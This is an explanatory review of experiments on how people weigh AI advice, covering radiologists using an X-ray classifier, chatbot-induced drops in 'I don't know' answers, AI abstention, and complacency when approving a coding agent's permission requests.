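Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 40% chance of a mass, which is odds of 2 to 3, or 0.67. A program then gives independent advice with a likelihood ratio of 6. Multiplying her odds by 6 gives 4, which is a probability of 80%. If she gives the advice half its proper weight on the logarithmic scale, she multiplies by the square root of 6 instead, about 2.4, and gets 62%.

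But the program and the radiologist usually look at the same image. If both are reacting to the same shadow, she has already counted some of the program's evidence. Say that the advice has a ratio of only 2 once she allows for what she knew. The right answer is then 57%. Her possible answers are:

| | Treats the advice as independent | Allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives it full weight** | 80% | 57% (correct) |
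| **Gives it half weight** | 62% | 49% |

A radiologist who makes both mistakes arrives at 62%, which is closer to the right answer than she would get by making only one of them. If someone taught her to trust the program fully but didn't mention the overlap, her answer would rise from 62% to 80% and become less accurate.

This also means that the weight of advice can be a poor guide when people combine evidence. Suppose that 20% of such patients have a mass. A program that combines only this base rate with evidence that has a likelihood ratio of 6 would report 60%. If that evidence is independent of the radiologist's, she should move from 40% to 80%, which is higher than the program's estimate. Her weight of advice would be 2, and most researchers would lower it to 1.

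### Radiologists who listened and did not improve

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues used this benchmark to study 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (working paper, current version August 2026). The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients and gave the probability of each abnormality. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that uses only the X-ray.

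The researchers ran three versions of the experiment because each has a weakness:

| Radiologists | What each one did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | Read 60 patients once, 15 in each condition | No one reads the same patient with and without AI |
| 33 | Read 60 patients four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between sessions | They might remember a patient |
| 35 | Read 50 patients without AI, then again with it | A second look might help by itself |

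Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by how close the answers came to the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.

By that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%, so they did not ignore it, but their average accuracy did not improve. The clinical history, by contrast, brought their probabilities 4% closer to the panel's verdicts.

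The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it gave high confidence that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it was uncertain. Underweighting alone can't explain the loss of accuracy, so the radiologists must have been making some other mistake. On this model, someone who adjusts in the right direction but not far enough gains less than she could, but does no worse than she would without the advice.

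To identify it, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model to the two versions in which radiologists read the same patient with and without AI:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

A perfect Bayesian would have b and d equal to 1 and use a likelihood ratio that allows for the overlap. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, with a likelihood ratio calculated as if the AI's evidence were independent. So the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its weight, and they did not account for having already used some of it. With these weights, the radiologist in the example above would finish at about 53%, fairly close to the correct 57%.

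In other cases the errors don't cancel. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, the radiologist puts the probability at 60%, and the AI says 30%. If she treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, she will raise her own, because 30% is well above the usual rate. But if both estimates are based on the same shadow, she should probably lower hers. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the evidence as independent would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those the AI made radiologists less accurate.

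I find the harm from uncertain predictions more convincing than the exact weights, since it comes directly from the experiment.

The weights depend on an indirect estimate of what each radiologist knew, and the team had not registered that part of the analysis in advance. The team did check one alternative explanation, that radiologists fear liability and so report the higher of their own probability and the AI's. Under that rule they would never lower an estimate, but the radiologists did so when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

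48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI, but neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy benefited more from the AI. This finding gives some support to the overconfidence explanation.

### Dividing the cases

If radiologists are bad at combining their own evidence with the AI's, a hospital might do better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases based on the AI's initial prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing.

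When a missed case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. When a missed case is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. It is best for the AI to decide alone when it is confident and for the radiologist to decide alone when the AI is unsure. If radiologists were ideal Bayesians, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

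The recommendation to keep radiologists and the AI apart depends on the radiologists' mistakes, and training might change it. The participants had seen fifty example predictions, but they had not spent months learning where this AI tends to fail. The calculation also treats one abnormality at a time and assumes that radiologists would read the same way if they knew the AI had already handled the easy cases. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether any of this applies to generative AI.

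The GPs' weight of 0.54 and the radiologists' weight of 0.26 cannot be compared directly, because they measure different things. The first is the share of the distance a GP moved towards the calculator's figure, and the second is a multiplier on the strength of the AI's evidence. The tasks differed too. The GPs had little reason not to adopt the calculator's figure, while the radiologists had to work out how much the AI added to their own reading. Both groups used the advice less than they should have, but only the GPs could have fixed this just by moving closer to the advice.

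### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Neither experiment shows whether people would have treated a human adviser differently. In experiments on algorithm aversion by Dietvorst and colleagues, people preferred their own or another person's forecasts to an algorithm's, even after seeing that the algorithm was more accurate. In experiments on algorithm appreciation by Logg and colleagues, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

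These results conflict less than their names suggest, because the people who showed aversion had seen the algorithm fail. Seeing how an algorithm performs seems to affect how much people rely on it. Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, describe two later studies in which people's reliance on an algorithm fell faster after bad advice than their reliance on a human did. They also list several studies in which people relied more on an algorithm after seeing it succeed.

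Their own experiment found both reactions. Participants played rock-paper-scissors over many rounds with help from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. In each round they made a provisional choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, decided whether to switch, and then saw how both choices would have turned out. Early errors by the algorithm made participants rely on it less, and early successes made them rely on it more. However, participants who had rejected the advice tended to reject it again whatever the outcome, while those who had accepted it reacted to the result. If the same happens at work, someone who at first dismisses a program may learn little from the times it was right.

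Doctors may rarely get the feedback that produces aversion. Pálfi and colleagues note that a GP sees too few patients with possible cancer, and learns the outcome for too few of them, to judge a risk calculator from her own experience. A radiologist who learns biopsy results gets more of this feedback.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still trust their own judgement more than either. In several of Logg and colleagues' tasks, participants gave algorithmic advice a weight of between 0.35 and 0.45. National security professionals tested by the same researchers gave it only 0.15 to 0.30, even on questions outside their own field.

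The task and the way the adviser is described also affect how people weigh advice. Baines and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred human advice for recognising an emotion in a photograph and AI advice for arithmetic. They suggest that some findings conflict because researchers described the adviser differently, which can make it sound more or less competent. So whether people are averse to algorithms depends on the algorithm, the task and what they have seen the algorithm do.

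### Slower answers to an AI

People might also treat AI advice differently without giving a different answer. van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, looked for this in response times. In two experiments, each with 46 members of the public, they showed participants X-rays with a verdict, "fractured" or "not fractured", and asked them to agree or disagree. They told participants that some verdicts came from an AI and others from people, described as other participants in the first experiment and as trained radiologists in the second. They did not check whether participants believed this.

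Participants took 90 milliseconds longer to answer when the verdict came from the AI in the first experiment, and 47 milliseconds longer in the second. To explain the delay, the researchers used a model in which people gather evidence for "agree" and "disagree" until one reaches a threshold. People might be slower because they gather evidence more slowly, start further from agreeing, or want more evidence before giving either answer. The results pointed to the third explanation. In the first experiment, the threshold was probably higher for AI advice whether people agreed or disagreed.

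This would be caution rather than a refusal to listen. In the first experiment, participants agreed with the AI about as often as with people. In the second, the clearest difference was on healthy X-rays with correct advice, where they agreed with the radiologists 92% of the time and with the AI 88% of the time.

The effect is small, and the modelling results are less clear in the second experiment, where the probability that the AI's threshold was higher ranged from 31% to 83%, depending on the type of answer. The general tendency to agree with any advice was also at least five times as large as the difference between advisers. Because participants saw the advice together with the X-ray, they had no earlier answer of their own to hold on to.

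### When keeping one's own view is right

Discounting advice is a mistake only if it deserved more weight. A radiologist may have good reason to hold to her view if she has information the program lacks. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray could be pus from pneumonia or blood from a tumour, and the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. A program given only the image can't take that into account. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists' own judgements contained information that the AI lacked. Among X-rays to which the AI gave similar probabilities, radiologists working without the AI gave higher probabilities to patients whom the expert panel judged to have the condition.

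Private information doesn't justify ignoring the advice, though. If the missing cough raises the probability of cancer, the radiologist should add that to what the program found. She also needs to check that the program lacks the information, because a risk calculator may already have counted the patient's age and symptoms.

The other good reason to hold to one's own judgement is that the advice is weak. If the program has a poor record on a certain type of film, she should give its advice on that type little weight, just as Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants gave less weight to a poor adviser. A single memorable error is much weaker evidence than a poor record, since even a program that is right 95% of the time will make many errors.

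Often people don't know how good the advice is. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that discounting it may then be a sensible habit, because outside the laboratory people who trust too easily can suffer serious harm. An adviser may be incompetent or have interests of their own. This is a reasonable defence of someone facing an unfamiliar chatbot, but it is less persuasive for a radiologist who has the program's error rates for her own hospital and could look up how often it was right when its reading differed from hers.

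## Taking the AI's answer without scrutiny

In most experiments on discounting, people have their own answer before they see any advice. Someone who opens a chatbot often has only a question, and gets a fluent answer within seconds. She may then stop thinking about the question and use the answer without checking it, simply because it is in front of her. This can happen even if the decision doesn't worry her, whereas buck-passers hand over decisions they find stressful.

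### Offloading and surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish two ways of using an AI's answer. Cognitive offloading means giving a tool a defined part of a task while keeping control of the reasoning, as when someone does a sum on a calculator. In cognitive surrender, the person gives up that control and accepts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3, reasoning that takes place outside the head. In their theory, a person who offloads keeps deliberating and uses the AI's output in her own reasoning, while a person who surrenders goes from a brief first reaction straight to the AI's answer without deliberating. Shaw and Nave don't consider surrender always irrational, since deferring to a more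 accurate system can be the best thing to do.

Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a radiologist asks a program to measure a spot on a patient's lung in last year's scan and this year's. She will order more tests if the spot has grown and send the patient home if it hasn't. The program reports no growth, so she sends the patient home. She gave the program one defined part of the task and chose the rule herself, which looks like offloading. But once she had the program's measurement, she had nothing left to decide, so its result in effect settled the case.

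When a radiologist accepts a program's measurements of two scans, it is better to ask whether she would have noticed a mistake she was able to notice than whether she repeated the measurement. Nobody calls it surrender when an accountant trusts a calculator. The radiologist kept control of the reasoning if she looked at both scans and saw that the program had measured the same spot each time. She lost it if the program could have measured a blood vessel on one of them without her noticing, even though her report would be identical.

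Programmers have the same problem when an AI writes their code. Osmani (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*, describes offloading as delegating the work while still owning the answer, and thinks most software engineers cross from offloading into surrender without noticing. A programmer who runs the tests but doesn't read the code is close to surrender. She knows the code passes the tests but couldn't say why it works or what the tests leave out.

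### Puzzles and a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

Shaw and Nave tested for surrender using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants typed their answers to seven puzzles. Those with access to AI could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle, ask it anything, and submit any answer they chose. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short explanation. The three preregistered experiments had 359, 485 and 450 participants. Shaw and Nave's combined analysis covers 1,372 people because it includes a small extra online sample.

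In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. The table shows how often people solved the puzzles in each experiment:

| Experiment | Condition | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No time limit or reward | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
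| 2 | No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 2 | 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| 3 | No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3 | Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The chatbot columns for experiment 2 cover only people who opened the chatbot on at least two puzzles, so the differences there are larger. The other experiments include everyone who could have opened it.

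The 80% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, and participants without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of the people who "followed" a wrong answer would probably have given it by themselves. The fall in accuracy better shows the chatbot's effect. When people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they solved at most 20% of the puzzles, since they had to override it to be right. People without a chatbot solved 46%. So the chatbot may have turned about a quarter of the answers from right to wrong, or fewer if people mostly opened it for puzzles they couldn't solve.

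The chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77% on average with it and 65% without it. Some of this increase was justified, because the chatbot's right answers helped people's accuracy more than its wrong answers hurt it. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy would be about 51%, compared with 46% without the chatbot. But confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy, and it did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

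### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. They opened the chatbot no more often than people without a time limit (on 50% of the puzzles, compared with 54%), and the two groups followed its wrong answers about equally often (72% and 75%). But regular users in a hurry solved only 12% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong. When it was right, they solved 71%, far more than people with unlimited time and no chatbot. Someone in a hurry therefore has the most to gain from a correct answer but also has trouble correcting a wrong one.

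In the third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group that got neither money nor feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% versus 88%), so they had not simply become suspicious of it. Because the same people got both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered. The feedback may explain much of the difference, because it let people discover that the chatbot made mistakes.

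However, money and feedback did not reduce the drop in accuracy that wrong advice caused compared with working alone. Participants in the rewarded group solved 64% of puzzles without the chatbot and 46% when it was wrong, a drop of about 19 percentage points. In the other group the drop was about 12 points. Rewarded participants resisted more of the wrong answers, but they were also better at the puzzles, so each wrong answer they followed was more likely to replace a right one.

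In the second experiment, about a third of participants opened the chatbot once or never, and they were about as accurate as people without it. Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more lost more accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Those who did well on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed thinking hard lost less.

Shaw and Nave classify how people responded when they opened the chatbot and its answer was wrong. They count following the wrong answer as surrender (73% of cases) and rejecting it for the right one as offloading (20%). In the remaining 7%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. This classification measures reliance but not scrutiny. Someone who works through the chatbot's explanation and finds it convincing counts as surrendering, just like someone who copies the answer without reading the explanation. Someone who ignores the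 chatbot and solves the puzzle alone counts as offloading, even though she delegated none of the work. The experiments show clearly that people's accuracy came to depend on the chatbot's, but not how many people stopped thinking. Measuring that would require a record of how long participants spent on the explanation or what they asked the chatbot next.

### Deciding whether to answer at all

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they would have preferred to give no answer. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith modeled that choice in 1996 for people reporting things from memory. In their model, a person finds her best answer and judges how likely it is to be right. She gives the answer only if her confidence is above a threshold, which depends on what she stands to gain and lose.

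Suppose a right answer earns an amount G, a wrong answer costs L, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If p is the probability that her answer is right, she can expect to earn p × G − (1 − p) × L by answering. This is more than zero when:

p > L ÷ (G + L)

If a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one costs 10 cents, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. Someone who is 40% sure would lose 2 cents on average by answering, so she should say "I don't know". If a wrong answer costs three times what a right one earns, the threshold rises to 75%. If a wrong answer costs nothing, the threshold is zero, and she has no financial reason to admit that she doesn't know.

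An AI could make people answer more often by raising their confidence or by lowering how confident they need to be before they answer. Someone with no idea of the answer may be 80% sure of it after reading it in a chatbot's reply, which is enough to meet her usual threshold. Or she may be only 30% sure of the chatbot's answer but enter it anyway, because it is available and leaving a blank would look foolish.

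### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which people could always decline to answer. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, because a language model trained on text would probably make up an answer. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, which got such questions wrong almost every time.

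In the first experiment (1a), participants could send each question to the model. The model failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so the replication (1b) and all later experiments used answers stored from 1a, three for each question. In the last experiment, a stored answer appeared beside every question whether or not participants wanted it. When money was at stake, participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

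| Study | People | AI advice | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | No | 36% | 6% | not given | not given |
| 1b | 310 | Stored, on request | No | 44% | 3% | not given | not given |
| 2 | 812 | Stored, on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
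| 3 | 843 | Stored, on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | Stored, shown unasked | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every comparison, "I don't know" answers nearly disappeared when people had the AI. The researchers assigned people at random, so the AI must have caused the drop. The drop was about as large in study 4, where nobody had to ask for advice, so an answer can have this effect even when people don't seek it out.

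Participants with the AI seem to have copied most of what it gave them. Of the 18 stored answers, two contain something that the researchers' marking list accepts: a green turtle and a white uniform (though with blue trim). Someone who copied everything would have got between 6% and 11% right, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the uniform. Participants with the AI and no money at stake got between 7% and 11% right.

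The fall in correct answers is harder to interpret than the fall in "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people gave up answers they knew or could have reached, but some of the lost correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The marking accepted "a car" for Monica's vehicle, and green, brown or blue for the turtle. A participant without the AI could therefore score by guessing that a turtle is green, while someone who copied "Alfa Romeo" from the AI got no mark.

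After each question, participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it, although accuracy with the AI was only about 10%. The 29.6 average may include very low ratings from people who had just said they didn't know, but even if all of those ratings were zero, the average for the remaining answers would be only about 36.

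People answered "I don't know" less often in study 2 than in the other studies, even without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that the confidence question may have encouraged people to guess, so they dropped it from the later studies.

### What money changed

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. They did not find this interaction in any of the three studies that tested it. In study 2, where participants read the payment rule only once, money had no significant effect on how often they said "I don't know", with or without the AI. In study 3, where a reminder appeared with every question, money raised the rate from 32% to 41% without the AI and from 2% to 8% with it.

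The researchers compared these increases in percentage points and found no significant difference between 9 and 6. In relative terms, the rate rose by about a quarter without the AI and more than fourfold with it. Neither comparison supports the prediction that AI makes people less responsive to the stakes.

Money also made people ask for the AI's advice less often. In study 2, they asked for it on 4.9 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.4 when it wasn't. In study 3, the figures were 4.5 and 5.3. They also got more questions right when money was at stake. In study 4, everyone saw the advice, yet money still doubled the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, so some people must have overridden it.

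Most people still answered far too often. Under the payment rule, the average participant with the AI would have lost 36 to 39 cents over the six questions. They could have avoided this loss by declining every question. Without the AI, the average loss was 3 to 7 cents.

### Is it a mistake to answer?

The researchers knew that the AI would fail on these questions, but the participants did not, so to them its answer was evidence. Someone who has no idea what colour the uniform was, but thinks a chatbot gets such things right three times out of four, should answer rather than say "I don't know", because under the payment rule she can expect to gain 5 cents.

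Many people could reasonably expect a chatbot to be right. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often answered correctly, though all three got the question about Monica's car wrong. Participants used a weaker model whose name they never saw, so their experience of better chatbots may have misled them.

The confidence ratings also support this objection. With money at stake, people without the AI had an average confidence of 38 but declined only 21% of the questions. If the ratings are roughly probabilities, many of them answered when their confidence was below the 50% threshold. People with the AI had an average confidence of 74 and declined 2%. Judged by their own confidence, they seem to have followed the rule better. Their problem was that their confidence had little to do with whether the answer was right.

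Marcoccia and colleagues reply that the AI was in fact unreliable, so the fall in "I don't know" cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This is true from the researchers' point of view, but a person can make a sensible decision on misleading evidence. They also point out that money led people to ask for less advice and get more answers right. They take this as a sign that the AI had reduced people's willingness to judge for themselves, not their ability to do so. This reply is better, because if the AI had convinced everyone, a few cents would have made no difference. Some people must have had doubts that they didn't act on when nothing was at stake. But the threshold model predicts this too, since people have no financial reason to act on their doubts when a wrong answer costs nothing.

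A person with a tentative answer should become less sure when the AI gives a different one, yet people with the AI were more confident and declined less often. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with the usual finding that people discount advice. However, they did not ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's, so some may have had no view for the AI to contradict.

It is also unclear how many people were suspending judgement without the AI, because the researchers counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know". A participant who wants to finish quickly might leave blanks when there is no AI and copy its answers when there is one. She would be disengaged in both cases, and the AI would only change which shortcut she took.

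The experiments show that a ready answer makes people much less likely to decline a question, and that people often fail to notice when the answer is invented. They do not show that people were unreasonable to answer, or that the AI lowered their threshold for answering. They also cannot show whether "I don't know" responses would fall as much if the AI were usually right, when answering more often would mostly be an improvement.

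To test the objection directly, researchers could tell some participants that the AI gets about one in ten of these questions right, and others that it gets nine in ten right. If people in the first group still stopped saying "I don't know", the objection would fail. The closest evidence so far is Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which participants learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right, yet still followed 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers. This is some evidence against the objection, but each participant had only seven puzzles, and so had seen few or no errors before each decision.

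### Confidence before and after asking

Film trivia and puzzles have short answers that are right or wrong, but people often ask chatbots for longer work that they can partly keep and partly change. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch asked 200 people in the United States to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. For each event, participants could request a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance. They rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each task.

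Participants requested the AI's plan for 81% of the events. They were more likely to request it, and followed it more closely, when they had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. When they requested it, 53% of their plans had a text similarity of more than 80% to the AI's, compared with 5% of the plans people wrote without it.

The researchers had removed one important step from each of the AI's plans. That step appeared in 30% of the plans by people who had declined the advice but in only 15% of the plans by people who had requested it. Those who requested it apparently didn't ask themselves often enough what the AI had left out. A missing step is harder to notice than a wrong one because the reader sees nothing to disagree with.

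Overall, though, the advice made the plans more complete. People who requested it included 55% of the steps in a model answer, and those who declined it included 27%. The most complete plan for each event also won a $10 bonus, so copying a long and detailed plan was a sensible way to compete. The comparison is also weaker because people chose whether to ask for advice. Those who declined may have been better planners or more interested in the task, which could explain why they remembered the missing step.

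Colombatto and colleagues also report that among people who requested advice, the more self-confident wrote slightly less complete plans. They conclude that AI advice disrupts people's sense of how well they are doing, but the evidence for this is weak. A confident planner who edits the AI's plan may cut some of the steps in the model answer, and so score lower without misjudging her ability. Also, among people who declined the advice, the more confident ones did not write significantly more complete plans.

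In a second experiment with 300 people, the researchers randomly chose who received advice. Those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. In the first experiment, self-confidence had grown more among people who declined the advice. But people may choose to work alone because they expect to do well, so the randomised experiment is better evidence of what advice does. If people credit themselves with part of the AI's work, they may feel less need to check it next time. They might also ask for less advice because they are more confident in themselves, or for more because they are more confident in the AI.

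### When the AI declines to answer

Part of the problem is that chatbots usually answer even when they are likely to be wrong. Developers can train a system to withhold its answer in such cases, which researchers call AI abstention. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how people respond to abstention. Earlier work reviewed in the paper found that people dislike it when a chatbot refuses a request for safety reasons, and that people looking up information rely less on wrong answers when the system says in the first person that it is unsure.

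In their experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants picked an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. One group received advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help. On two randomly chosen decisions, this group saw only "No advice available."

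Both groups then received advice on the last two decisions. The AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it:

| | AI had always advised | AI had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highest (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two rows was significant, so abstention affected the self-rated experts differently from the others. The fall among the others was not significant in the main analysis and may be due to chance.

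Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own judgement, and are more open to advice when they have to do this less often. After the task, participants rated how mentally demanding it had been, and their ratings fit this explanation. However, the experiment doesn't rule out two other explanations. First, people who had read that the AI gives advice only when it can help had a reason to take its later advice more seriously. Second, when the AI gave one group no advice, it recommended a particular good option to the other group, whatever they had picked. Some of them had already picked the other good option, so the AI seemed to be correcting a good choice. Confident people may have found this irritating and stopped listening, in which case abstention helped mainly by sparing them poor advice.

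Switching to the AI's answer doesn't always improve a decision, because a person may only be moving from one good option to another. Wolczynski and colleagues report exploratory evidence that abstention also made self-rated experts accept advice more often when it would improve their choice.

The researchers made the AI abstain at random so that they could study people's reactions to abstention itself. In a real system, the AI would abstain mostly on hard cases, so its abstention would be informative. A person who understood this would become less sure of her own answer too, and might look for more evidence or say that she doesn't know. Participants in this experiment couldn't do that because they had to choose one of the options. It therefore remains unknown whether an AI's abstention makes people more willing to say they don't know.

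Users would also have to recognise abstention. If a program gives no result for a mammogram because its confidence is too low, a radiologist could easily assume that it found nothing. That could lead to errors of omission, as in the electronic prescribing experiment. If the program instead reported that it could not assess the film, she would at least know that she has to judge it alone.

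## When people stop checking

When a system is nearly always right, its users have little reason to check its work, because checking takes time and rarely finds an error. Someone who accepts its output without reading it may be neglecting the job, or may have correctly judged that a check isn't worth the time. Distinguishing the two requires some idea of how valuable a check is.

### What a check is worth

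A check pays for itself when:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that the check catches and corrects it, L is the loss from an uncorrected error, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a developer uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands for her. A faulty change costs her company $500. She catches and corrects 60% of faults when she checks, and each check takes $6 worth of her time. Checking a faulty change saves $300 on average, so checking is worthwhile if more than 2% of changes are faulty.

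Now suppose the developer bears only a tenth of the loss, because colleagues and customers bear the rest. Checking a faulty change then saves her $30, so she gains from checking only if more than 20% of changes are faulty. At an error rate of 10%, skipping a check saves her $6 and causes an average loss of $30, of which she bears only $3, so she can skip it even when she is paying full attention.

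Below the threshold, it is reasonable to skip most checks, but errors are seldom spread evenly. Neglect here means skipping a check that one had reason to think was worth more than it cost. If 1% of all changes are faulty but 6% of the tenth that involve payments are, checking a payment change saves $18 on average, and checking any other change saves about $1.30. A developer who reads every payment change and approves the rest unread is sampling sensibly, although she reads only 10% of the changes. A colleague who reads the first 10% of changes to arrive each day has the same checking rate but is neglecting the payment code.

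Checking also shows how often the system is wrong, a benefit the formula leaves out. Learning this may take more checks than people expect. If each check catches 60% of faults, the developer needs about 250 clean checks in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. Fifty clean checks rule out only error rates above roughly 10%.

### The complacency experiments and an objection

Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before coding agents existed. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a simplified flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system occasionally missed a fault, and participants had to notice and step in. They caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability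 was constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, so the problem seems to arise when monitoring competes with other work.

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that a missed failure doesn't show that anyone was complacent. A person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so even if she divides her attention as well as possible, she will sometimes be looking at the fuel when a gauge goes wrong. To show that she was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often she should have looked at the gauge and show that she looked less often. The 1993 experiments counted missed failures but didn't count how often participants looked. Participants whose automation was sometimes poor also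 had good reason to look at the gauges more, so some of the difference between the groups may have been sensible.

The formula above is a rough version of the standard Moray and Inagaki wanted. Few studies of current AI systems apply any such standard, and most still count the errors people missed.

### After a run of correct outputs

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, and nearly all of these requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how people respond to these requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session, and partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in the session and about 5% of the time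 when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so L was close to zero for them. A developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. Low stakes could explain why testers caught so few dangerous commands overall, but not the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes didn't change during the session. Testers may have got used to harmless requests or become tired. The two groups may also have differed from the start. Someone who clicks quickly gets through more requests, so unless Anthropic picked the moment at random, the late group may have contained more quick clickers.

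People may also hand over more work without trusting the system more. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, analysed completed sessions from 56 people at an Italian technical university. Participants answered questions about seven short videos, saw what they took to be an AI's answer to each, rated their trust in it, and said how they would use the AI for a similar task in future. They chose to use it and verify its output in 58.7% of cases, to reject its help in 29.1%, and to delegate fully in 12.2%. The odds of choosing a greater degree of delegation rose by 22% with each successive video, roughly tripling between the first and the seventh, while trust ratings showed no such trend.

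This is weak evidence that checking declines with practice. Chiatti and colleagues treat the trend as exploratory and can't separate growing comfort from fatigue. Participants also only said what they intended to do. Ticking "use with verification" takes no effort, so the 58.7% may reflect what people think they ought to do more than what they would do when busy. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording what people actually hand over, how they inspect it and when they take back control, but they have not yet built a system that does this.

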